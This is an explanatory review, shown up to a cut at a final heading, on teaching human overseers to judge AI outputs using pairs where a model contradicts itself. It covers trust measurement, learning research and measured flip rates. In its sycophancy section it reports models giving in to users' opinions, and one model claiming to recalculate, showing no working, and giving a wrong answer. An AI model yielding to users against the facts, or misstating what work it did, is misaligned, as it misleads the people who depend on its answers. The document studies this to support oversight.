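# Teaching Human Overseers with Cases Where a Model Is Inconsistent

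## What overseers are taught and how their trust is measured

Hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems for decisions in which a mistake can hurt someone. A common safeguard is to have a person, called an overseer, accept, reject or correct the system's outputs before they take effect. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) split the work into monitoring the system and intervening when something is wrong. They add that organisations must assign people to the role and train them for it.

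One idea for training overseers is to show them cases in which the model contradicts itself. A teacher picks an inconsistent pair, meaning two near-identical inputs that call for the same answer but get different ones from the model, and shows the overseer both. The aim is to teach overseers when to doubt the model, but they might instead come to doubt everything it produces, or learn nothing.

Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital that runs software over head CT scans to find acute haemorrhage, which is fresh bleeding inside the skull. The software highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a bleed. A radiologist looks at both the flag and the scan. If she agrees with the software, she reports the finding. If she thinks it has flagged something harmless or missed a real bleed, she overrides it and changes the report. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false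 alarm can send a patient to an unnecessary procedure. Other people also monitor the system, such as safety officers who look for drift over months, but the radiologist has to judge each output as it arrives.

### One pair in full

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested nine models that read images and answer in text by asking them the same questions about chest X-rays in different words. One of them, Google's medical model MedGemma 4B, answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Does the image demonstrate fluid in the pleural space?" about the same X-ray. The two questions mean the same thing, because a pleural effusion is fluid in the pleural space, the gap between the lung and the chest wall. The researchers ran the model with its randomness switched off, so only the wording changed.

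One of the two inconsistent answers must be wrong, but the pair alone does not show which. To find out, a teacher needs a label from an expert. Many training schemes supply one through ground-truth feedback, telling people the correct answer after each decision. If a lesson combines pairs with feedback, an experiment has to separate their effects before anyone can attribute a benefit to the pairs.

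It can be hard to tell whether two questions "call for the same answer." A model that answers yes to "Is there an effusion?" and no to "Can an effusion be ruled out?" is consistent, even though its answers differ. To exclude such cases, Sadanandan and Behzadan had a language model check whether each paraphrase would get the same answer on every possible X-ray, and kept only those that passed. But some of their printed examples are less clear than the effusion pair. One uses "collapsed lung" to mean pneumothorax (air in the pleural space), and another uses "lung collapse" to mean atelectasis (lung tissue that has lost its air). A radiologist could take either phrase to mean either condition. An overseer who studied those pairs might conclude that the model is erratic when the question was ambiguous.

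General-purpose language models have the same fault. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them on reworded factual and mathematical questions. Rewording typically changed average accuracy by five percentage points or less, but on up to 23% of questions the model switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the accuracy figure alone would not reveal.

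It is more useful for an overseer to learn a failure pattern, a description of a type of input on which the model is often wrong, than to learn only that the model sometimes flips its answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe a tendency that may be close to such a pattern. MedGemma 4B tends to answer yes to casual wording and no to formal clinical wording. One of the five pairs they print shows the opposite, so the rule is loose at best.

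Inconsistent pairs resemble counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to an input that would have changed the model's output. In an inconsistent pair, the change should not affect the output, whereas a counterfactual explanation may describe a change that should, such as a higher income on a loan application.

### Before the work or during it

A second answer can be used in two ways. A trainer can show an overseer the effusion pair during onboarding, before she starts to work with the model. When she later sees new patients, she gets one answer for each and has to rely on what she learned in training. Alternatively, the hospital can build the second question into the software, so that she sees the answers to both wordings side by side for every patient. She then needs no theory of the model, because a disagreement between the answers is a warning about that particular patient.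 She would probably lose this benefit if the hospital removed the display.

Evidence for the second design is therefore weak evidence for the first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Its list of common interventions that helped includes second opinions, which people receive while they decide, but not lessons built from inconsistent pairs.

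*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) reports an experiment with the Monday design, but without inconsistent pairs. Its 418 participants, all lay people in the UK, received one of five versions of information about an AI system for detecting skin cancer, then judged 15 of its predictions. A test of inconsistent pairs would need roughly this design, with the pairs as one of the five versions.

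### Good and bad outcomes

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the model is usually right and low where it is usually wrong. Matching the model's overall accuracy is not enough. If a model is right 80% of the time and an overseer accepts a random 80% of its outputs, her trust matches its accuracy, but her decisions do nothing to separate right outputs from wrong ones. In every 100 outputs, she rejects an average of 16 right ones and accepts an average of 16 wrong ones.

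Overreliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe what people do, regardless of how they feel about the model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a programmer who overrelies by accepting generated code with a security hole.

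Two well-known and opposite tendencies lead people to these errors. Automation bias, documented in experiments across many fields, is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. Algorithm aversion, studied in separate experiments, is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. A lesson made of inconsistent pairs is meant to reduce automation bias, but because it shows people errors, it could easily cause algorithm aversion.

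That bad result is called blanket distrust. Overseers accept fewer outputs, whether right or wrong, and get no better at telling which are which. This is easy to mistake for success. The table gives invented but plausible figures for an overseer who checks 100 yes-or-no outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and reverses the answer whenever she rejects one. It covers her work before any teaching and after two different lessons.

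| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | All outputs accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 |
| After teaching that calibrates | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |
| After teaching that causes blanket distrust | 48 | 6 | 54 | 62 |

Both lessons raise the number of errors she catches from 4 to 14 out of 20, but she rejects 8 correct outputs after the first lesson and 32 after the second. An experimenter who counted only caught errors would rate the lessons equally good. This could happen in practice, since Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of their 22 experiments measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance.

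### Three measures that mislead

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The usual measures of trust capture that effect only indirectly.

Trust questionnaires measure how people feel about a system. After either lesson in the table, the overseer would probably report less trust than before, and an analyst could not tell from her score which lesson she had taken. How people feel about a system also may not match how they use it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people rely on tools they distrust when they are short of time. People can also report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, participants averaged 3.93 out of 5 on a 30-item questionnaire before judging the predictions and 3.89 afterwards. These averages don't show whether anyone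 trusted the right predictions more than the wrong ones. The participants also used a slider to rate their trust in each of the 15 predictions, which is a better measure if the analyst compares the ratings for right and wrong predictions instead of just averaging them all.

An agreement rate is the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In the table it falls from 92% to 78% after the good lesson and to 54% after the bad one. A 78% rate doesn't by itself show good judgment, because someone who accepted 78 of 100 outputs at random would have the same rate while accepting about 62 right outputs and 16 wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of the switch fraction, which counts how often people who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer, whether or not that answer was right.

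Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, can rise without the overseer getting any better at spotting errors. In the table, an overseer who starts out suspicious (bottom row) and merely relaxes (top row) goes from 62 correct answers to 80. Team accuracy does rank the lessons in the table correctly, and it was the most popular measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 experiments.

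This effect can be large in real decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment where people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Unaided people were right 51% of the time, and the model was right 87% of the time. Accepting every output would have raised people's accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, but taught them nothing about when the model fails.

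Accuracy also depends on how often the model errs in the test. If the overseer had the same habits as in the table but saw 50 right outputs and 50 wrong ones, she would get 57.5 answers correct on average before teaching and 65 with blanket distrust. Teaching blanket distrust, which did harm in the first test, therefore appears to help in this one. This is a practical problem for experimenters, who often add extra errors to a test so that they have enough to study.

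### Separating skill from suspicion

We still need a way to distinguish between an overseer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and her general willingness to accept outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, provides one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to overseers who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

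The theory pictures each output as leaving an impression of credibility. Right outputs on average look more credible than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The overseer sets a cut-off and accepts everything above it. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. An experimenter can work out both from two acceptance rates:

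d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. A negative c means the person leans toward accepting outputs, and a positive c means they lean toward rejecting them.

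Before teaching, the overseer accepts 95% of right outputs and 80% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.80 (1.64 − 0.84) and a criterion c of −1.24. After the calibrating lesson, the rates are 90% and 30%, d′ rises to about 1.81, and c moves to −0.38. After the lesson that causes blanket distrust, the rates are 60% and 30%, d′ is almost unchanged at about 0.78, and c moves to +0.14. Because c rises after both lessons, a drop in acceptance does not by itself prove that a lesson has failed.

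Berger and colleagues applied these formulas to 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, in tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In cases where people's own judgment differed from the model's, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about +0.63, which means they tended to stick with their own judgment.

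That 0.43 is not comparable with the 0.80 in the invented example, because Berger and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas the example counts every output. The choice reflects a dispute about what reliance is. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, researchers check whether people accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones. Under the "appropriateness" view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, people first answer alone, and researchers count only the cases in which the model then contradicts them. Its supporters argue that cases of agreement are ambiguous. For example, a radiologist who sees a bleed for herself and accepts the software's flag has shown that she can read a scan, but not that she knows anything about the software.

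Their point matters for teaching because the d′ in the 100-output example reflects knowledge of both the subject and the model. An hour of ordinary practice on scans could therefore raise it without any inconsistent pairs. A fair experiment needs a comparison group that sees the same scans without the contradictions. The stricter count also has a drawback, because an overseer at work often sees the output first and never records an independent answer.

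Published rates of overreliance need the same caution. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the harmful switches by all initial disagreements, including those in which the model was right. By that formula, the people in Berger and colleagues' data overrelied about 8% of the time. Dividing the same switches by only the disagreements in which the model was wrong gives 20%.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, also uses d′ and c but counts a corrected error as the hit. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so readers need to check the convention before comparing c across papers. The paper also addresses a problem with small tests, where an overseer may catch every error and so have an acceptance rate of zero, for which z is infinite. The standard correction adds one half to the count and one to the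 total, so 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21.

Small samples are a bigger problem than infinities. With 20 wrong outputs, changing one decision shifts the acceptance rate by five percentage points. By the usual approximation, the rise in d′ from 0.80 to 1.81 is a little under twice its standard error, which for one overseer is barely distinguishable from luck. Experimenters need many overseers or many more wrong outputs. Some avoid the problem by instead measuring simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output on a new input, but that is a different skill. An overseer might predict that MedGemma 4B will answer yes to a casually worded question and still not know whether there is fluid in the chest.

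A suspicious criterion can still be right, because the best cut-off depends on how often the model errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula. If there are 80 right outputs to 20 wrong ones and both mistakes are equally harmful, the overseer should reject only when what she sees is more than four times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a needless rejection, that factor drops from 4 to 0.4, and she should reject freely.

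By that reasoning, blanket distrust can be better than no teaching. The distrustful overseer catches 10 more errors than the untaught one and rejects 28 more correct outputs, which is better overall whenever a missed error does more than 2.8 times as much harm as a needless rejection. Missing a brain bleed may well do more harm than that if a rejection leads only to a second look at the scan. But a hospital can make overseers stricter by telling them to be stricter, so teaching them with inconsistent pairs is worth their time only if it raises d′.

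## Theory: what an inconsistent pair can teach and how it can mislead

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures are difficult or impossible to detect without comparing a model's responses across inputs. One of their examples is a model that adapts too much to each user. Each conversation may look sensible by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares two of them. An overseer who sees one answer per patient never makes this comparison, so an inconsistent pair gives her information that her ordinary work does not.

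### From flips to errors

Suppose a tester gives a model N pairs of inputs, and both inputs in each pair have the same single right answer. If the model flips, meaning its two outputs for a pair differ, at least one of them is wrong. If it flips on a share f of the pairs, at least fN of its 2N outputs are wrong, so its error rate is at least f/2. For example, a model that flips on 20% of pairs is wrong on at least 10% of the inputs.

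Madani, Pennock and Flake showed in *Co-Validation* (2004) that the rate at which two separately trained models disagree sets a lower limit on their error. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) derives this limit from the triangle inequality, by which two models cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. In an inconsistent pair, two wordings take the place of the two models. The article also reports that for pairs of neural networks trained on the same data, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. If the same held for two wordings, a 20% flip rate would mean an error rate of about 20%. But a single network answering two wordings may be more likely to repeat its own mistakes, in which case its flip rate would understate its error rate by more than disagreement between two networks does.

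The f/2 floor applies to the error rate averaged over both wordings. If a tester pairs each original question with a paraphrase and finds 20% flips, the model could be wrong on 20% of the paraphrases and on none of the originals. An overseer whose hospital uses only the original wording might never see an error of this kind.

The floor on the error rate also depends on the two inputs having the same right answer. Faghih and colleagues filtered their reworded questions by software and then had people check about 1,250 pairs. Depending on the dataset, the people agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that both questions meant exactly the same thing. If 8% of pairs had different right answers and the model correctly changed its answer on all of them, a 20% flip rate would imply an error rate of at least 6%, not 10%, and a 5% flip rate would not imply any errors.

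Consistent answers do not prove that a model is right. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives the same answer twice is either right twice or wrong twice. A model that gives different answers on 20% of pairs has an error rate of 10% if it is right on all the others and 90% if it is wrong on all the others. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) illustrates this with two experts taking a test. Experts who disagree cannot both have a perfect score, but experts who agree on everything could have any score, including zero.

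*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reaches a similar limit using pairs of opposite statements, such as one that 61 is less than 72 and one that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The paper finds that, without labelled answers, such contradictions give the best available lower bound on the errors that models share, and that the only upper bound is loose.

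Consistent errors are a practical problem too. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied cases where a language model gave the same wrong answer in every sampled response. These errors were at least as frequent in larger models as in smaller ones. The researchers repeated the same prompt instead of rewording it, so the result applies to pairs only by analogy. But if it carries over, and larger models make fewer errors overall, contradictions will expose a smaller share of their errors.

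A model's contradictions may not show an overseer which topics it is weakest on. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models' self-consistency on medical concepts with their vulnerability to a set of known medical mistakes, across 440 combinations of model and concept. Within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict vulnerability on that concept. Among models with similar benchmark knowledge, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable. This link across models is statistically modest (p = 0.036), and the mistakes come from a single collection, but it is still a reason not to teach overseers that a self-consistent model is probably right.

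### Five pairs out of a thousand

A lesson has room for only a few pairs, so someone has to choose them. If a tester tries two models on 1,000 pairs each, and one flips on 10 pairs and the other on 200, their error rates are at least 0.5% and 10%. But if a teacher picks five striking flips from each model to show a class, the two lessons will look the same.

What a learner should conclude depends on how she thinks the teacher chose the cases. If she knows that the teacher looked for flips, she can infer that any model with at least five flips would have produced the same lesson. The lesson then shows her that the model can contradict itself, which she may have already assumed, but it gives her no reason to think she has the worse model.

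If she takes the five pairs for a random sample, she will err in the other direction and greatly overestimate the flip rate of either model. Five flips in a row are about three million times as likely from the model that flips on 20% of pairs as from the one that flips on 1%. If she started out treating every flip rate as equally likely, she should now expect the model to flip on about 86% of pairs. So a reasonable person could learn nothing about the flip rate from these five pairs or come to distrust everything the model says, depending on how she thinks the teacher found them.

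A teacher could correct for this by stating the rate, as in "The model flipped on 10 of 1,000 pairs, and here are five of them." A teacher could also draw the pairs at random. A random sample of 20 would contain no flips about 82% of the time for the better model and about 1% of the time for the worse one, so the class would usually get the right impression. But a class studying the better model would spend most of the lesson on pairs where the model doesn't flip.

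A flip rate has to come from realistic pairs, because a tester who searches for wordings that make the model flip will find more flips than an overseer would see at work. A fair rate helps the overseer decide how much evidence to require before rejecting an output. If flips accounted for all of the two models' errors, right outputs would outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1 for the better model and by 9 to 1 for the worse. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she should require about 22 times as much evidence to reject an output from the better model.

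Knowing how often the model fails changes only an overseer's response criterion, which is how readily she judges an answer to be wrong. To improve her discrimination (d′), which is her ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, she has to learn something from the pairs about what the model's failures look like.

### The case for teaching by contrast

There is good evidence that people learn from well-chosen contrasts. Schwartz and Bransford (1998), in *A Time for Telling*, ran three classroom experiments on teaching the psychology of memory. Students looked for the important patterns in simplified data from classic experiments and graphed what they found. They then heard a lecture or read a text that explained the patterns. About a week later, they predicted the results of an experiment they had not seen.

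In the third experiment, 36 students learned the same set of concepts in one of three ways. Those who analysed the cases and then heard a lecture made 43.8% of the possible predictions. Those who spent the lecture time analysing the same cases again made 16.7%, and those who summarised a textbook chapter before the lecture made 14.6%. Neither analysing the cases nor hearing the lecture helped much without the other. This suggests that a trainer should let an overseer puzzle over some inconsistent pairs and then explain them.

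In an earlier experiment in the series, each student analysed one set of cases and read a summary of another, and the lecture covered both. Students averaged 93% on a true-or-false test and did well on both sets of concepts. But when they had to make predictions, they mostly used the concepts whose cases they had analysed. A trainer who gave only the true-or-false test could easily miss this difference. An overseer could likewise pass a quiz on a model's weaknesses and still fail to recognise one when she encounters it.

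*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) pooled 57 experiments, with 336 tests in total, in which learners compared cases. These learners scored on average 0.50 standard deviations higher than control groups (this measure is Cohen's d, which is different from d′). Many of the control groups had weak lessons, and some had none. The advantage over learners who studied the same cases one after another was 0.37, which is the fairer figure for a trainer who has already decided to show overseers some examples.

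The benefit varied a great deal with how teachers ran the comparison:

| Feature of the lesson or test | Effect (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Teacher explains the principle after the comparison | 1.18 |
| Teacher explains it before | 0.37 |
| Teacher does not explain it | 0.47 |
| Learners look for similarities | 0.68 |
| Learners look for similarities and differences | 0.28 |
| Learners look only for differences | −0.19 |
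| Test follows immediately | 0.57 |
| Test comes on a later day | 0.22 |

These figures compare different studies, so other differences between them could explain part of the gaps. Direct experiments do support explaining afterwards. *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) reports that when adolescents were taught physics, explaining the concepts before they worked on problems could undermine their learning of the underlying structure. The drop on later days matters for onboarding because what overseers learn has to last for months.

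A learner who sees two nearly identical questions with opposite answers will tend to look for the difference, and looking only for differences did worse than the alternatives. That negative figure rests on seven tests from a single experiment, and Alfieri and colleagues call it tentative. They also note that most of the studies taught a single idea and did not ask learners to tell two ideas apart, as an overseer must do with right and wrong outputs. A trainer could avoid a focus on differences alone by showing several pairs whose answers flip for the same reason and asking what the pairs have in common.

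Showing cases side by side may not be enough. In an ordinary category-learning exercise, people guess which category an item belongs to and then hear the right answer. Patterson and Kurtz (2020), in *Comparison-Based Learning of Relational Categories (You'll Never Guess)*, note that in this exercise, showing two members of a category at once gives no advantage over showing the same number of items one at a time. They suspect that guessing interferes with comparing. If so, a trainer who shows pairs but also asks for a verdict on each and then gives the right answer may lose much of the benefit of the pairs.

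In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) tested how people learn to tell categories apart. They showed 120 students six paintings by each of 12 artists. For half the artists, the six paintings came in a row, and for the other half they were mixed with other artists' work. The students then had to name the artists of new paintings. At first they were right 61% of the time for artists whose work they had seen mixed and 35% for those whose work they had seen in a row.

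A follow-up with 80 students comes closer to an overseer's task, because the students only had to say whether a new painting was by one of the artists they had studied. They recognised 77% of paintings by artists from the mixed condition and 67% of those by artists from the blocked condition. They wrongly accepted similar paintings by unfamiliar artists at about the same rate in both conditions, so mixing made them better at telling studied artists from unfamiliar ones, not just readier to say yes.

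In the experiment with 120 students, 78% did better with mixed paintings than with blocks, but 78% said afterwards that blocks had worked at least as well. Overseers' opinions of a training course may be just as unreliable.

*Similarity matters* (2019), a meta-analysis of 59 studies of mixing, found an average benefit of 0.42 on a scale close to Cohen's d. The benefit was larger when the categories resembled each other. This is encouraging because right and wrong outputs from a fluent model often look alike. The benefit was also larger for paintings (0.67) than for mathematics (0.34). Mixing had no reliable effect for expository texts, and blocking worked better for lists of words (−0.39). On this evidence, contrasts should help a radiologist who compares scans more than an editor who checks a chatbot's prose.

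### Flips with a cue and flips without one

None of these learners was studying an AI system, and all of them had a real pattern to find, since every artist had a style and every set of memory data followed a principle. Schwartz and Bransford suggest that the key feature of good contrasting cases is that they fit the goal of the lesson. For an overseer, a contrast therefore has to expose a feature that is associated with errors and that she can see in her later work, which an inconsistent pair may or may not do.

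A flip is cued if it follows a recognisable feature of this kind. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports that a model asked how A relates to B sometimes works out how B relates to A and then fails to reverse the result. If A is north of B, for example, it correctly reasons that B is south of A and then answers that A is south of B. An overseer who has seen a few such cases can learn to check the direction whenever the working runs in the opposite order from the question. This rule applies to questions she has never seen, and it also indicates which answer is wrong. The paper also reports errors in working that involved negative numbers, a feature that is just as easy to spot.

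An uncued flip does not track any such feature. The two questions about pleural effusion would be an example if the same change of wording made no difference, or had the opposite effect, for other patients. Such a pair proves that the model was wrong once, but it doesn't show the overseer what to look for in the next patient. The only general conclusion she can draw is that the model is unreliable to some unknown degree.

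A made-up example shows how much depends on the cue. Of a model's 100 yes-or-no outputs, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and an overseer who can't tell which are wrong accepts them all. She then learns a cue that appears on 20 outputs, 14 of them wrong. If she reverses those 20, she gets 88 correct answers, and her d′ rises from zero to about 1.96. If her lesson contained only uncued flips and led her to reverse 20 outputs at random, she would average 68 correct answers, with a d′ of zero.

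Real cues may be weaker. If only 8 of the 20 cued outputs were wrong, reversing them all would leave her with 76 correct answers, fewer than if she had ignored the cue. She would still gain by rechecking those 20, since 40% of them are wrong, compared with 15% of the rest. So a cue can help an overseer decide which outputs to check even when it is too weak to justify rejecting them, and an experiment that allows only "accept" or "reject" may not measure this benefit.

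Many flips fall somewhere between the two kinds. For example, MedGemma 4B tends to say yes to casually worded questions and no to formally worded ones. This tendency is a loose cue, and an overseer should give less weight to a yes after a casual question and to a no after a formal one. She can do this only if she sees the question, and in many products the software writes it.

The cue may also lie in what the two inputs share. A model might be inconsistent mainly on scans with very little fluid, where even a weak influence from the wording is enough to change its answer. An overseer who studied the wording would then learn a false rule and miss the useful one, which is about the X-ray. An overseer might notice this only after seeing several pairs, which is another reason to ask learners what the pairs have in common.

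One objection to the whole approach is that once a trainer can describe a cue clearly enough to teach it, an engineer may be able to remove the problem, for example by making the software always use the same wording. The remaining flips would then tend to be uncued, and overseers can learn the least from those. The objection does not apply to hospitals that buy a model they cannot change, or to cues in the patient's scan that no rewording removes.

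### Rival predictions

A learner who sees a few inconsistent pairs might draw any of four conclusions, and each would affect her later decisions differently.

| What the learner concludes | Outputs with the cue | Outputs without the cue | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This cue goes with errors | Accepts fewer | No change | Rises | Rises |
| The model is unreliable | Accepts fewer | Accepts fewer | No change | Rises |
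| These cases were exceptions | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Only outputs with this cue are risky | Accepts fewer | Accepts more, including wrong ones | Rises or falls | Rises or falls |

The bottom row describes false reassurance. In the example with the strong cue, 6 of the 20 errors occurred without the cue. An overseer who switches from checking every output to checking only the cued ones could miss errors she would once have caught. A lesson that presents consistent answers as safe could do the same harm, because a model can make the same error twice.

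To tell these outcomes apart, an experimenter has to test learners on inputs with and without the cue and report the two sets of results separately. If every test input carried the cue, a learner who had become suspicious of everything would look the same as one who had learned the rule.

The theory also predicts that cued pairs should raise d′ and uncued pairs should mostly raise c. Five uncued pairs should reduce trust by about the same amount whether the model flips on 10 or 200 of 1,000 pairs, unless the teacher states the rate. If the teacher does, learners with the model that flips less often should stay more trusting. An explanation should help most when it follows the pairs and help little when there is no cue to explain. Any gain in d′ should be smaller a week later than on the day of the lesson.

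## Measurements of how often models are inconsistent

To teach with inconsistent pairs, a trainer needs a supply of them and needs to know how often the model changes its answer. Testers get both by taking inputs like those an overseer will see, making a second version of each with a change that should not affect the answer, and running the model on both. They might reword a question, reorder its options, swap a patient's name, or add a line with the user's opinion.

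Tests for inconsistency are older than chatbots. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method for testing language software. It included invariance tests, such as swapping one city for another in a message to an airline and checking that the software still classifies the customer's mood the same way. In the same year, Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, in which experts edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that change the right answer, to expose models that ignore the edits. Later researchers studied prompts. Faghih and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which trivial changes to a prompt's format changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers on average.

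### Ruling out bad pairs and chance

A tester first has to make sure both versions ask for the same thing. Faghih and colleagues had a language model write paraphrases and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used the model to judge whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program to check that each version implied the other.

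The tester also has to rule out chance, because a model that runs with some randomness can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model says yes 80% of the time to each of two wordings of a question. A tester who runs each wording once will see different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the wording has no effect. If she runs each wording nine times and compares the majority answers, they will differ only about 4% of the time.

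*FormInv* (2026) reports a test of this kind on reworded mathematical theorems, with eight runs per version. The researchers counted a flip as systematic only if the model got the reworded theorem right in at most a quarter of the runs. Claude Haiku flipped on 37.5% of the theorems it had got right in their standard wording and flipped systematically on 35.4% of those theorems, so chance explained few of the flips.

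Some testers switch the randomness off instead, but the overseer's own software may leave it on. Others measure the noise. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reran identical descriptions of emergency patients through Gemini 3 Flash and got a different answer 0.4% of the time. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) made trivial edits, such as changing punctuation or one synonym, and found that about 5% of decisions flipped. A 4% flip rate would be well above the noise from identical reruns but within the noise from trivial edits.

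Published rates also depend on how researchers count. Sadanandan and Behzadan count a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer, so trying more paraphrases can only raise the rate. In Faghih and colleagues' data on a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's result for the original wording differed from its majority result across the wordings on 3% of questions, but at least one wording's result differed from the majority on 15%. Sadanandan and Behzadan also left out the 3% to 9% of responses that their software could not read as yes or no, including hedges such as "possibly". An overseer might well regard a "yes" and a "cannot determine" about the same X-ray as a contradiction.

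### The rates

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports the highest rate of inconsistency among these studies, for a medical model answering questions about chest X-rays. By contrast, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a model that never changed its answers when users disagreed with it.

| Study | Inputs | Change | Flip rate |
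|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Factual and mathematical questions | Rewording | GPT-4.1: 3% to 14%, depending on the question set |
| *FormInv* | Theorems the model knows | Rewording | Claude Sonnet: 10.6%; Claude Haiku: 35.4% |
| *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* | Chest X-ray questions | Rewording | 74% before targeted training, 13% after |
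| Young and Matthews | Emergency patients | Gender and first name | 9.9% to 43.8% across five models |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Decisions such as hiring and lending | Name or other demographic detail | 0% to 5% across 11 models |
| Huang and Zhang | Moral judgments | User states the opposite opinion | 0 to 38 points above the control, across 11 models |

The X-ray model was right 78.7% of the time before the extra training, which seems to contradict the rule that the error rate is at least half the flip rate. This is probably because a flip was counted whenever the answer changed on any one of several paraphrases. An overseer who was told only the 74% flip rate would think the model was much less accurate than it was.

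Huang and Zhang tested the newest models in the table, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4.1 is several generations old, so the rewording figures for it are weak evidence about models on sale at the end of 2026.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not reliably make it more consistent. Faghih and colleagues found that it made six models from the Qwen 3 family more consistent on factual and mathematical questions. When Young and Matthews asked their five models to reason step by step about patients, four of them flipped their answers more often, and all five agreed less with the scores human staff had given.

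### Answers that follow the user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. It is a particular problem for overseers because they often tell the model what they think. A radiologist who types "I don't see an effusion, do you?" may get her own view back and mistake it for a second opinion.

Huang and Zhang replayed conversations in which a model had already answered a question. They added one line from the user, asked for the answer again, and compared the result with a control that lacked only that line. One question was whether it was acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 said yes in all 21 trial runs and gave the same answer in the control. When the user said with fair confidence that it was wrong, the model agreed.

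The moral questions have no agreed right answers, so these flips do not count as errors, and Huang and Zhang therefore also used arithmetic problems. When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and when it did, it usually reached the right answer. It was far more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 was more likely to give up a right one. In one printed example, Haiku wrote that it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong result.

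In that example, the model changes its answer without showing new working, which is a cue an overseer could use. When users disagreed with Haiku 4.5 and its reply showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. The evidence comes from two models and one type of arithmetic problem, so a trainer should check the cue on the model the overseers will use.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports four rates: changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, each measured both when the user's opinion is correct and when it is not. A single flip rate would have combined Sonnet's corrections with Haiku's changes from right to wrong. A trainer who picks pairs only from cases where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one would teach overseers never to challenge the model, which would be bad advice for anyone working with Sonnet 4.6.

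How often a model flips also depends on how the user disagrees. GPT-5 mini's flip rate rose by 38 points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 when the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another. Across ten models, the ranking by flip rate under stated opinions had almost no relation to the ranking under questions, so an overseer can learn little about one kind of disagreement from pairs that show the other. In *Who Flips?* (2026), the rates at which seven models gave in to counterarguments spanned 80 points, while making the arguments longer changed any one model's rate by at most 10.5.

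### Decisions that change with a demographic detail

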